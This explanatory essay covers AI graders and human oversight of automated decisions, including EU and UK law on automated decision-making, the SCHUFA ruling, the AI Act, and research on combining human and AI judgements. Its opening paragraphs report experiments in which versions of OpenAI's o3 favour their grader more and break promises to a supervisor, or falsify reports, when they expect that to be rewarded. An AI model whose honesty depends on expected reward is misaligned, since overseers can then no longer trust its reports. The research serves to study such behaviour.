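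Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more often, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

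Another experiment tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needed the tool to finish a task.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading the documents, so they didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. Its good behaviour in that condition seems to have depended on the reward it expected. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave similar results.

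These results come from unfinished versions of one model on a narrow range of tasks, and the grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, not an AI judge. They don't show how a released model with safety training would behave. But any grader used to reward answers gives a model an incentive to learn what that grader scores highly, and more features unrelated to quality affect an AI judge's scores than affect the results of code tests.

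If a developer uses the same judge for training and for the final evaluation, a high score may show only that the model has learned to produce what that judge scores highly. A different judge would be a better check, provided it doesn't share the first one's biases. Human graders can also miss when a model behaves well because it expects to be graded. Højmark and colleagues' approach of changing what the model expects can help detect this in a way that more grading can't.

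## European rules on when a person must decide

European law limits how far a company can automate decisions about people, though a company needs no one's permission to have one AI model grade another. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, bans some fully automated decisions unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act will also require companies to design certain systems so that people can oversee them. Both laws are based on the assumption that involving a person protects the people affected by the decision.

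### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this right as a ban in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

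The ban has three exceptions. According to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, an organisation may automate such a decision with the person's express consent, when it is necessary for a contract, or when EU or national law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

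Article 22 doesn't define how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The Article 29 Working Party (2018), then the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, wrote in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* that a token gesture isn't enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

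Under Article 22, someone rejected by a machine alone can demand that a person look at the case. This right does not apply if an employee was already meaningfully involved in the decision. A company can therefore reduce its obligations by adding a reviewer, and it has a reason to call the review meaningful whatever the reviewer does. If the review is poor and no one challenges the company's claim, the applicant may be worse off than under full automation.

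The contract exception is also debatable, because a company could nearly always employ someone to decide. The privacy site datenschutz notizen reports that Austria's regulator accepted the exception for an energy supplier that used credit scores. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission has proposed letting companies rely on the exception even where a person could have made the decision. The EU's data protection bodies responded in a joint opinion, announced in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* in February 2026, that they want to keep the ban in principle.

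### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit information company, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it made no decisions itself because its clients chose whom to lend to.

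On that view, nobody would have had to give OQ a useful explanation. The lender might have had a duty to explain an automated decision but generally wouldn't have known how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have had no such duty.

The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's view in December 2023, in what Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes as its first chance to interpret Article 22. The judgment, the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), works through three conditions:

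1. There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that when a score is too low, the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases.

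Where a score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision, even if a bank employee later signs the refusal. The Court reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies get round Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

The ruling didn't make credit scoring illegal. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains that the German court still had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception. In a later case, C-203/22, the CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach their result. PwC Legal links both rulings to changes SCHUFA made to its score in 2026.

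The Court did not settle how much a person must contribute for the score to lose its determining role. According to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, Article 22 doesn't apply if someone at the bank makes the final decision after real deliberation, but a pretence of review doesn't count. The Court also considered only a score from an outside company. Its reasoning probably covers a bank that calculates its own score and has an employee approve the result, although the bank would then have the information needed to explain it.

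Agreement with a score doesn't by itself show how much the score influenced a decision. Suppose loan officers refuse 96 of 100 applicants with low scores. If they would have refused 94 without seeing the score, the score made little difference. If they would have refused only 60, it led them to refuse about 36 more people. A lender could find out by having a second group of officers judge a random sample of the same applications with the score hidden. By contrast, whether New York's hiring law applies depends largely on how much weight an employer says it gives a tool.

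### How the United Kingdom changed the rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the change.

| | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions made solely by machine | Banned unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows them | Generally allowed, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data |
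| What keeps a decision outside the rule | Human involvement, which Article 22 doesn't define | "Meaningful" human involvement, judged partly by how far the decision rests on profiling |
| What the person can do afterwards | Ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision | The same, and the organisation must also tell them about the decision |

A British lender can therefore automate its refusals without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the data. The protections apply mostly after the decision and help only people who use them. British law is more explicit than EU law that a nominal reviewer doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, but ministers can make regulations specifying what does. The change doesn't affect Ofqual's separate rule against using AI as the only marker of a student's exam.

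### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act imposes its main duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's general guide, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring, software that sorts CVs, and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Systems that decide whether someone is eligible for public benefits are also high-risk, according to the Commission's *Essential Services*.

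Unlike Article 22, these duties apply even when a person makes the final decision. Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. A program that only suggests which applicants to interview would still be covered.

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* distinguishes high-risk AI systems in schools from exempt ones. Systems that propose grades for tests counting towards a final result are high-risk, as are learning assistants whose reports help a teacher decide those grades. A tool that looks for odd patterns in marks teachers have already given is exempt, provided a person investigates what it finds. A program that checks a teacher's draft exam for ambiguous wording is also exempt. These exemptions don't apply to systems that profile people, so a program that re-marks every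 essay to check the teacher might not qualify, because it also evaluates the students.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out what oversight requires. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, must make it possible for overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
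- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

The provider builds some of these measures into the system and identifies others for the organisation using it to carry out. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

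People who know about automation bias can still fall for it, and training won't help a marker who has no time to disagree with the machine. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can't control staffing at a school or a bank, although Article 26 does require the organisation using a system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

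These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include education, hiring and public services. The date for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products is 2 August 2028. The amended *Article 113* applies both dates to the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

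The original deadline for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal nine days before that date, postponed it. Its stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. By October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Systems already in use that are intended for public authorities could have until 2 August 2030, the final deadline given by the commentary site datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

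### Does a human check protect people?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Many allow a government to use a risky algorithm if a person can correct it. But the evidence he reviews suggests that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right. The human check therefore makes a flawed system look acceptable without fixing it. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

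Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. He wants the public to be able to review that case before the agency adopts the system. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the person and trust the machine. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

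The claim that people oversee algorithms badly is easier to test than the claim that oversight rules legitimise the algorithms. A survey of policies can't show that an agency would have abandoned a tool without rules that offered human review as a safeguard.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the first claim. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a discriminatory system and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight didn't prevent the discriminatory system's bias from affecting decisions. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias,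 though their own prejudices still had some effect. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

The experiment used simulated decisions, and professionals might take more care over real applicants. But its participants do the job in question, unlike those in many such studies. Its results are also consistent with the American hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, in which people largely adopted the AI's racial bias.

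The professionals may not have been careless. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally well qualified, and a tool rejects 30 of the men and 40 of the women. Ten women have lost out because of their sex, but a reviewer reading the 40 women's files one at a time may find a plausible reason for every rejection. Because the discrimination is visible only in the totals, telling reviewers to be more alert won't help much, but someone who compares rejection rates could find it in minutes.

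One reply to Green is that a human decision-maker provides accountability even without improving accuracy, because a named official can be questioned and made to give reasons. This argument has some force in a court or a benefits office, where people may reasonably feel that someone responsible owes them an answer. It has much less force if the official can't see how the score was calculated, or gets into trouble for departing from it. The official may then be answerable for a decision that was effectively someone else's, which is the outcome Green fears.

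The right to contest a decision is a better reply, because the person affected often has information that neither the machine nor the reviewer has. If a bank refuses a loan because of a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, a loan officer may have no reason to doubt the record, but the applicant will spot the error. Evidence that officials miss mistakes in routine checks doesn't show that they would ignore a specific, documented complaint.

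Even so, contesting decisions helps only the people who contest them, as with rescoring in Texas. If a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and 5% of them complain, and 60% of those complaints succeed, the successful complaints correct 30 refusals and leave 970 in place. A woman rejected by the biased tool above would probably not complain, because her rejection would look ordinary.

European rules also don't rely entirely on human checks. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must also require appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. Human oversight can also work well, as it did when Swedish radiologists rejected most of the AI's highest-risk flags in breast screening and kept false alarms down. Green's demand for evidence seems right for routine review, but it is not a good argument against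 letting people contest decisions, and he doesn't offer it as one.

### Records that show whether review is real

An organisation can produce evidence about its own reviewers from records that it probably keeps already, plus one test. All of them can mislead.

**Override rates** are the easiest measure to collect. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is suspicious unless the machine is almost perfect. Otherwise, the rate means little unless we know how often the machine is wrong, even if every override is right. In this invented example, two offices each review 1,000 machine decisions and override 2% of them, always correctly.

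| | Machine's errors | Errors corrected | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Office B | 200 | 20 | 180 |

Office A's reviewers make no mistakes, while Office B's miss nine errors in ten. Setting a target override rate would not help, because staff told to override 5% of cases can pick them at random. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people followed the fair and the discriminatory system equally often, so no one could have told from the override rate which system they were using.

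**Time per case** can prove that a review was not real, but it can't prove that one was. Most people read about 240 words a minute, so a 1,200-word file takes five minutes to read, and a reviewer who approves it in 20 seconds hasn't read it. Averages can hide such quick approvals. If a reviewer approves nine files in 30 seconds each and leaves one open over an hour's lunch, the average is almost six and a half minutes. The share of cases closed faster than anyone could read them is more useful, though a short time may be reasonable for some cases, such as an application that lacks a required document.

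**Access to evidence** shows whether a reviewer could have disagreed on good grounds. The records should show what the reviewer could see, which documents they opened, and whether they opened them before or after seeing the machine's output. A loan officer who sees only the score can't check it. Opening a document doesn't mean reading it, though, and even a full file may contain no evidence independent of the data the machine used. If the same incorrect debt appears in both the file and the data behind the score, an officer who compares them will find no discrepancy.

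Planted errors come closest to measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes. The organisation adds cases with known wrong outputs to the ordinary queue, as exam boards do with seeded answers, and makes sure none of them leads to a real decision. If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors (75%), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 84%, because the sample is so small.

That figure will be too high if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, if staff learn to recognise them, or if they are so common that reviewers become unusually suspicious. The test also needs cases that the machine got right, because a reviewer who overrides everything would catch all 60 errors. Discrimination may not be visible in any single file, so the organisation should also plant pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnic origin. It should send the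 two versions to different reviewers, each with the machine's recommendation for that version, and compare the decisions across many pairs.

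## How to choose who has the final say

A law can require a person to take part in a decision, but it can't determine which arrangement makes the fewest mistakes. In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked a version of that question, which was whether an expert or a fixed formula better predicts what a person will do, given the same facts about them.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, recall that the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of the about 20 studies Meehl had available. The oldest, from 1928, covered 3,000 prisoners released on parole in Illinois. The formula simply counted how many of 21 factors were in a prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success slightly better than the count did, but were much worse at predicting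 failure and left many cases undecided.

By 1996, 136 studies had compared experts' predictions with a formula's. The formula clearly won in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts clearly won in eight. A clear win meant a gap at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more. The eight exceptions had no subject or type of expert in common, so they don't point to a field where experts are reliably better. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

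These studies tested how well people combine facts, not how well they gather them. In one from 1941, a scale for predicting how psychiatric patients would respond to treatment correctly identified 85% of those who didn't improve, while the hospital's psychiatrists identified 49%. Yet many of the scale's 30 items were clinicians' impressions of the patient. So people can be valuable observers even where a formula should make the final judgment.

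Grove and Meehl also answer the objection that sensible professionals use both methods. Using both doesn't settle which to follow when they conflict. If the formula's prediction supports parole and the psychiatrist opposes it, the board still has to grant or deny parole.

### What happens when people see the AI's answer

The early studies mostly compared experts with formulas. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

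| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the stronger one alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. In one set of experiments, people alone classified 81% of bird photographs correctly, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In another test with the same design and an equally accurate AI, the task was to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%.

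The average of −0.23 may slightly exaggerate the loss. Whichever party scores higher in an experiment has probably had some luck, so "the better of the two" is a demanding baseline. But luck can't explain why the result was positive or negative depending on who was stronger. The experiments also predate today's models. If AI is now the stronger party in more tasks, more workplaces will resemble the hotel-review task, where AI was stronger, than the bird task.

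In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, a reply first posted in 2025, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. A typical participant judged 30 cases in one session without practice and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers behind the analysis included conditions with such feedback. People and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone in conditions with feedback (0.12), and slightly worse in those without it (−0.17). Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with clear losses when people got no feedback (−0.31) and with apparent gains when they did (0.30), though the true effect in the second case could be zero.

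A lack of feedback could plausibly explain why explanations have so often disappointed, because people can't learn which explanations to trust without seeing outcomes. But none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference. Feedback is also hardest to provide where it would matter most. A radiologist may wait two years to learn about a missed cancer, and a judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

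### The override test

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The AI alone would be right on 900 and a person alone on 850. The organisation shows people the AI's answer and lets them override it. Call the share of the AI's errors that they correct *h*, and the share of its correct answers that they spoil *f*:

correct decisions = 900 + 100*h* − 900*f*

The AI's correct answers outnumber its errors nine to one, so overriding helps only if *h*, the share of errors people correct, is more than nine times *f*, the share of correct answers they spoil. People who correct 40% of the errors and spoil 5% of the correct answers gain 40 cases and lose 45, which lowers the number of correct answers from 900 to 895. That result is better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone, the same pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found on average.

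For an AI with accuracy *a*, overriding helps only if:

*h* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The required ratio is 4 when the AI is 80% accurate, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. A review step that improved decisions can therefore make them worse after the organisation buys a better model, even if the reviewers are as careful as before.

Real reviewers often fail this test. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, in which the AI averaged 77% accuracy. When the AI correctly contradicted people, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases. Combining these averages with how often each kind of conflict arose implies that people corrected about 45% of the AI's errors and spoiled about 18% of its correct answers. The ratio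 of these two rates is 2.5, below the 3.3 required for an AI with 77% accuracy.

### Asking people before they see the AI

An organisation can instead collect the two judgements independently. If the person's errors in the example are unrelated to the AI's, both are right on 765 cases (0.85 × 0.90) and both are wrong on 15. They disagree on the other 220, so the total number of correct decisions depends on who settles those cases.

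| Who settles the 220 disputed cases | Disputes settled correctly | Correct decisions in total |
|---|---|---|
| The first person | 85 | 850 |
| The AI | 135 | 900 |
| A second person, judging independently | 187 | 952 |

The last row is the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI decide separately, their shared answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give its accuracy, for people with accuracy *p* and an AI with accuracy *a*, as:

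accuracy = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*ap*

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with the first, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. In the example, they add up to 0.952. The process takes 1,220 human readings. A majority vote of three people, with the third consulted only when the first two disagree, would be right on 939 cases and need 2,255 readings.

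The figure of 952 holds only if errors are unrelated, but real errors tend to coincide because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose the first person and the AI are both wrong on 60 cases instead of 15. No one will notice those errors, because the two agree. They now disagree on only 130 cases, and the AI is right on 90 of them. If the second person tends to make the same mistakes as the first, they might be right on only half of those 90, and on 34 of the other 40. Adding the 810 cases that the first person and the AI both got right gives a total of 810 + 45 + 34 = 889, which is worse than the AI alone.

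Berger and colleagues found this when they simulated the tree on six sets of past decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of rearrest. In all six, the tree was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the three-person vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions, but it was less accurate than the AI alone. The tree is therefore a good replacement for panels of people, but these data don't support adding it to an AI that is already more accurate than the panel.

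*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and decides. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall. The people breaking the ties had no earlier answer to defend. When the AI was right, they sided with it in 71% of disputes, twice as often as people who had received its answer as advice. They were worse at rejecting the AI's answer when it was wrong, which they did in 47% of those disputes. By the same rough arithmetic as before, they settled about 62% of all disputes correctly, almost the same as the AI's own rate, so on average the tree would have done about as well as the AI alone.

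The gain over AI advice required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. An organisation can give these disputed cases to its best people. In the datasets that allowed the comparison, the weakest third of participants did 17 points better in a tree with a strong tie-breaker than with AI advice. But these results came from simulations built from judgements that people had made for other purposes. In practice, the second person would know that every case they received was disputed and might judge differently.

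In a cheaper variation, the same person decides, looks at the AI's answer, then decides again. In *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues compared this with ordinary advice and with a tree in four studies of doctors reading scans, heart traces and endoscopies. The tree was the most accurate in three studies, at 85% to 89%, while ordinary advice was the most accurate for heart traces, at 82%. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is best everywhere, so each organisation has to test its own.

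### Sending only some cases to people

In both of these arrangements, a person reads every case. Suppose instead that the organisation sends people only the 200 cases, out of 1,000, on which the AI is least sure. The AI alone would be right on 130 of those and 770 of the other 800, for a total of 900. People are right on 160 of the 200. That 80% is below their usual 85%, because these cases are hard, but well above the AI's 65%. Routing therefore produces 770 + 160 = 930 correct decisions, and people read only 200 cases. If people had been right on only 120, routing would have lowered the total to 890, so the organisation has to measure how people do on the cases it plans to send them.

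A low-confidence score, like the one Texas uses for essays, shows where the AI is likely to make mistakes but not whether a person would do better. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right on a case and a person has a 55% chance, the AI should decide. If the AI has an 80% chance and a person has a 95% chance, the person should decide. Routing by the AI's confidence alone sends the first case to the person and leaves the second with the AI.

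Learning to defer trains a model, called a router, to decide whether the AI or a person should handle each case. The developer collects past cases with the AI's answer, a person's own answer and the correct one. The router learns which kinds of case the AI and people each handle better, and it sends a new case to a person if the expected gain justifies the time spent reading it. Some versions train the AI and the router together, so that the AI can specialise in the cases people find hard. The method needs records of cases that people judged without seeing the AI's output and for which the correct answer is known, and many organisations lack these. A router trained on one group's answers may also send the wrong cases to the staff who replace them.

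The arrangements differ greatly in cost.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Human readings |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 900 | 0 |
| Person alone | 850 | 1,000 |
| Person decides with AI advice | 895 | 1,000 |
| 200 uncertain cases go to people | 930 | 200 |
| Confirmation tree, unrelated errors | 952 | 1,220 |
| Confirmation tree, shared errors | 889 | 1,130 |

Routing prevents 30 errors with 200 readings, or about seven readings per error. Switching from routing to the tree prevents at most 22 more errors and takes 1,020 more readings, or about 46 per error. If a reading costs $5, routing is worthwhile when an error does more than about $33 of harm, and the tree is worth the extra readings when an error does more than about $232 of harm. An error at a cancer clinic would easily do that much harm, but an error on a school's practice test probably wouldn't.

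### Sending part of a case

Human effort can also go to part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, call this dispatching. They divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as clarity and originality. An AI scores all ten and a person judges only a few. Under a linear model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is:

value = (effect on the overall score)² × variance in human judgements that the AI's scores can't predict

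Suppose the effect on the overall score is 2 for originality and 3 for clarity, and the unpredictable variance is 0.04 for originality and 0.01 for clarity. Multiplying the squared effect by the variance gives 0.16 for originality and 0.09 for clarity, so a person should judge originality, although clarity affects the overall score more. If an AI rates every paper two points too high on some aspect, a person isn't needed for that aspect, because a formula can subtract the two points. But if it gives every paper the same score, its scores don't help predict how a person's scores would differ between papers. Sending people the aspects on which they were expected to disagree most with the AI worked badly, because some of that disagreement was predictable and a formula could have corrected it.

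Tan and colleagues tried the method on 3,408 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Using only scores from the language model GPT-5-mini, their model predicted a paper's average review score with an error of about 0.70 points. Adding human judgements on three of ten aspects reduced the error to 0.475, slightly better than human judgements on all ten without the AI (0.481). The three aspects were always originality, significance, and whether the evidence supports the claims, so a fixed rule to ask about those three would have done just as well here.

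The result probably overstates how well the method works. A language model extracted the judgements about single aspects from old reviews, without any reviewer answering questions about them, and the scores to be predicted came from those same reviews. When the researchers predicted other reviewers' scores instead, three aspects still gave about 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten would have given. The researchers don't claim that the method saves reviewers' time, since someone who judges only originality still has to read the paper.

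The formula never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it. A factor that rarely varies can't do much to predict an average score, even if it is serious when it does come up. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that people always judge certain factors, regardless of the formula. Having people judge ethics added one question per paper and made almost no difference to accuracy.

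### Why confidence isn't enough

An organisation can't safely replace this record-keeping by asking the person and the AI how sure they are and combining the answers. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that no rule for combining them is safe, even if both parties are perfectly calibrated. Calibrated means, for example, that 60% of the cases to which someone gives a 60% chance of a yes turn out to be a yes.

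Here is an invented set of 100 cases in which both parties are calibrated.

| Cases | Person's estimate | AI's estimate | Cases that are really a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 20% | 10 |
| 10 | 20% | 60% | 10 |
| 40 | 60% | 60% | 20 |
| 40 | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The person estimates a 60% chance of yes for 50 cases, of which 30 are yes, and a 20% chance for the other 50, of which 10 are yes. The AI's estimates have the same totals, though not always for the same cases. Each answers yes when its estimate is above 50%, and each is right on 70 cases. In 20 cases, one party estimates 60% and the other 20%. Averaging gives 40%, so the combined answer is no, but the correct answer in all 20 is yes. The combination is right on only 60 cases, fewer than either party alone. Following whoever is more confident gives the same result.

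The theorem covers every rule that turns such estimates into a yes or no without using chance or any other information. Unless the rule in effect always follows the same party, it is less accurate than the worst party on some possible set of cases. Peng and colleagues assume that all errors count equally.

This worst-case result doesn't show that combinations usually fail, but it does show what is missing, which is a joint record of both estimates and the correct answer. An organisation with records like the table would notice that every case with conflicting estimates was a yes. It could then answer yes whenever either estimate was 60%, and be right on 80 cases. Learning to defer depends on the same kind of record. The other way to avoid the problem is to have independent errors, which is what makes majority votes work. The confirmation tree is a majority vote that takes the third vote only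 when necessary, so it also has no guarantee if errors are related.

The theorem allows one exception. A calibrated party who is completely certain is always right, so the other can safely give way. An organisation could let the AI decide and allow people to override it only when they are certain, for instance because the scan belongs to a different patient. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a person who is right in 95% of all the cases where they feel that sure may be wrong far more often in the few where the AI disagrees. Real people are also sometimes certain and wrong, so even these overrides need checking.

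### When errors differ in cost

Counting correct decisions treats all errors alike. Suppose the 1,000 cases are scans, 200 of which show disease, and the 895 correct decisions from the override example break down as follows.

| | Missed disease | False alarms | All errors | Cost if a miss counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 60 | 100 | 260 |
| Person decides with AI advice | 10 | 95 | 105 | 145 |

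The reviewers fail the test for accuracy but reduce the total harm by nearly half. Before crediting them with that reduction, the clinic should lower the AI's threshold for flagging a scan and see whether the AI alone can make the same trade of accuracy for less harm. The confirmation tree can also make such trades, depending on how many scans the AI flags. If the AI flags every scan, one person's suspicion is enough to recall a patient, and if it flags none, both people have to be suspicious. Settings between these extremes give intermediate results.

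Costs also determine whether a person's knowledge is of any use. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that someone can know things the AI doesn't and still add nothing, if that knowledge never changes what it is best to do. Treating a patient is better than not treating when the chance of disease is above:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

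Suppose the AI estimates a 30% chance of disease, and a radiologist's reading would change that to 45% or 15% with equal probability. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold for treatment is 50%. The patient goes untreated whatever the radiologist reports, so the reading is informative but has no value for this decision. If a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops to about 17%, and the AI alone would recommend treatment. A reading that lowers the chance to 15% would reverse that decision. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is then 0.85 with treatment and 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 without it, so the reversal reduces expected harm by 0.10. This happens half the time, so the reading is worth an average of 0.05, a twentieth of the harm of a false alarm.

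Shah and colleagues call this reduction in loss "boundary regret" and prove that its average equals the value of consulting the person. This is a form of a long-known result about the value of information, and their contribution is using it to decide which cases people should review. They tested it on 500 chest X-rays, with five radiologists and five conditions. When false alarms and misses were weighted equally, the radiologists who improved the AI's predictions most also tended to improve its decisions most. When a false alarm was weighted five times as heavily as a miss, 18 of the 25 pairings of radiologist and condition had no case in which the radiologist's reading would have changed the decision.

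With equal costs and enough time to review a fifth of the cases, choosing them by boundary regret raised accuracy by 16.4 percentage points, compared with 14.4 for choosing the cases nearest the AI's threshold and 7.6 for choosing at random. Choosing the cases nearest the threshold is simpler and would probably be good enough for most organisations. The test counted the majority opinion of the other four radiologists as the right answer, so a radiologist got credit for sharing their mistakes, and the gains may be too high. The boundary regret method also assumes a fixed list of possible actions, so it leaves out contributions such as a radiologist's suggestion of another kind of scan. If the stated costs ignore harm to some group, the method will send too few of that group's cases to people, so Shah and colleagues recommend checking who loses human review.

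### Reasons other than accuracy

An organisation may have good reasons to accept more errors, but it should know how many. In the example, having a named person decide every case with AI advice leads to 35 more wrong decisions and 800 more readings than routing, but it makes someone responsible for each decision. Someone can also be responsible for a system without reading each case, by setting its threshold, answering for its error rate and stopping it when necessary. This seems enough for most decisions that are minor or easy to reverse, but too little for a jail term. In a confirmation tree, at least one person has reached the final answer independently, which is a better basis for responsibility than approving the machine's answer.

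Reviewing only appeals takes much less work than reviewing every case, and it makes the override test easier to pass. Suppose the AI decides all 1,000 cases and 60 people appeal, 20 of them against wrong decisions. The appealed cases have two correct decisions for every error, compared with nine across all cases. Reviewers who correct 40% of the errors and spoil 5% of the correct decisions will fix eight and spoil two, which raises the number of correct decisions from 900 to 906 after 60 reviews. They may do better because appellants bring evidence, but appeals can't replace checks on the cases of people who don't appeal. The reviewer should be someone who had no part in the first decision, which in a tree may mean finding a third person.

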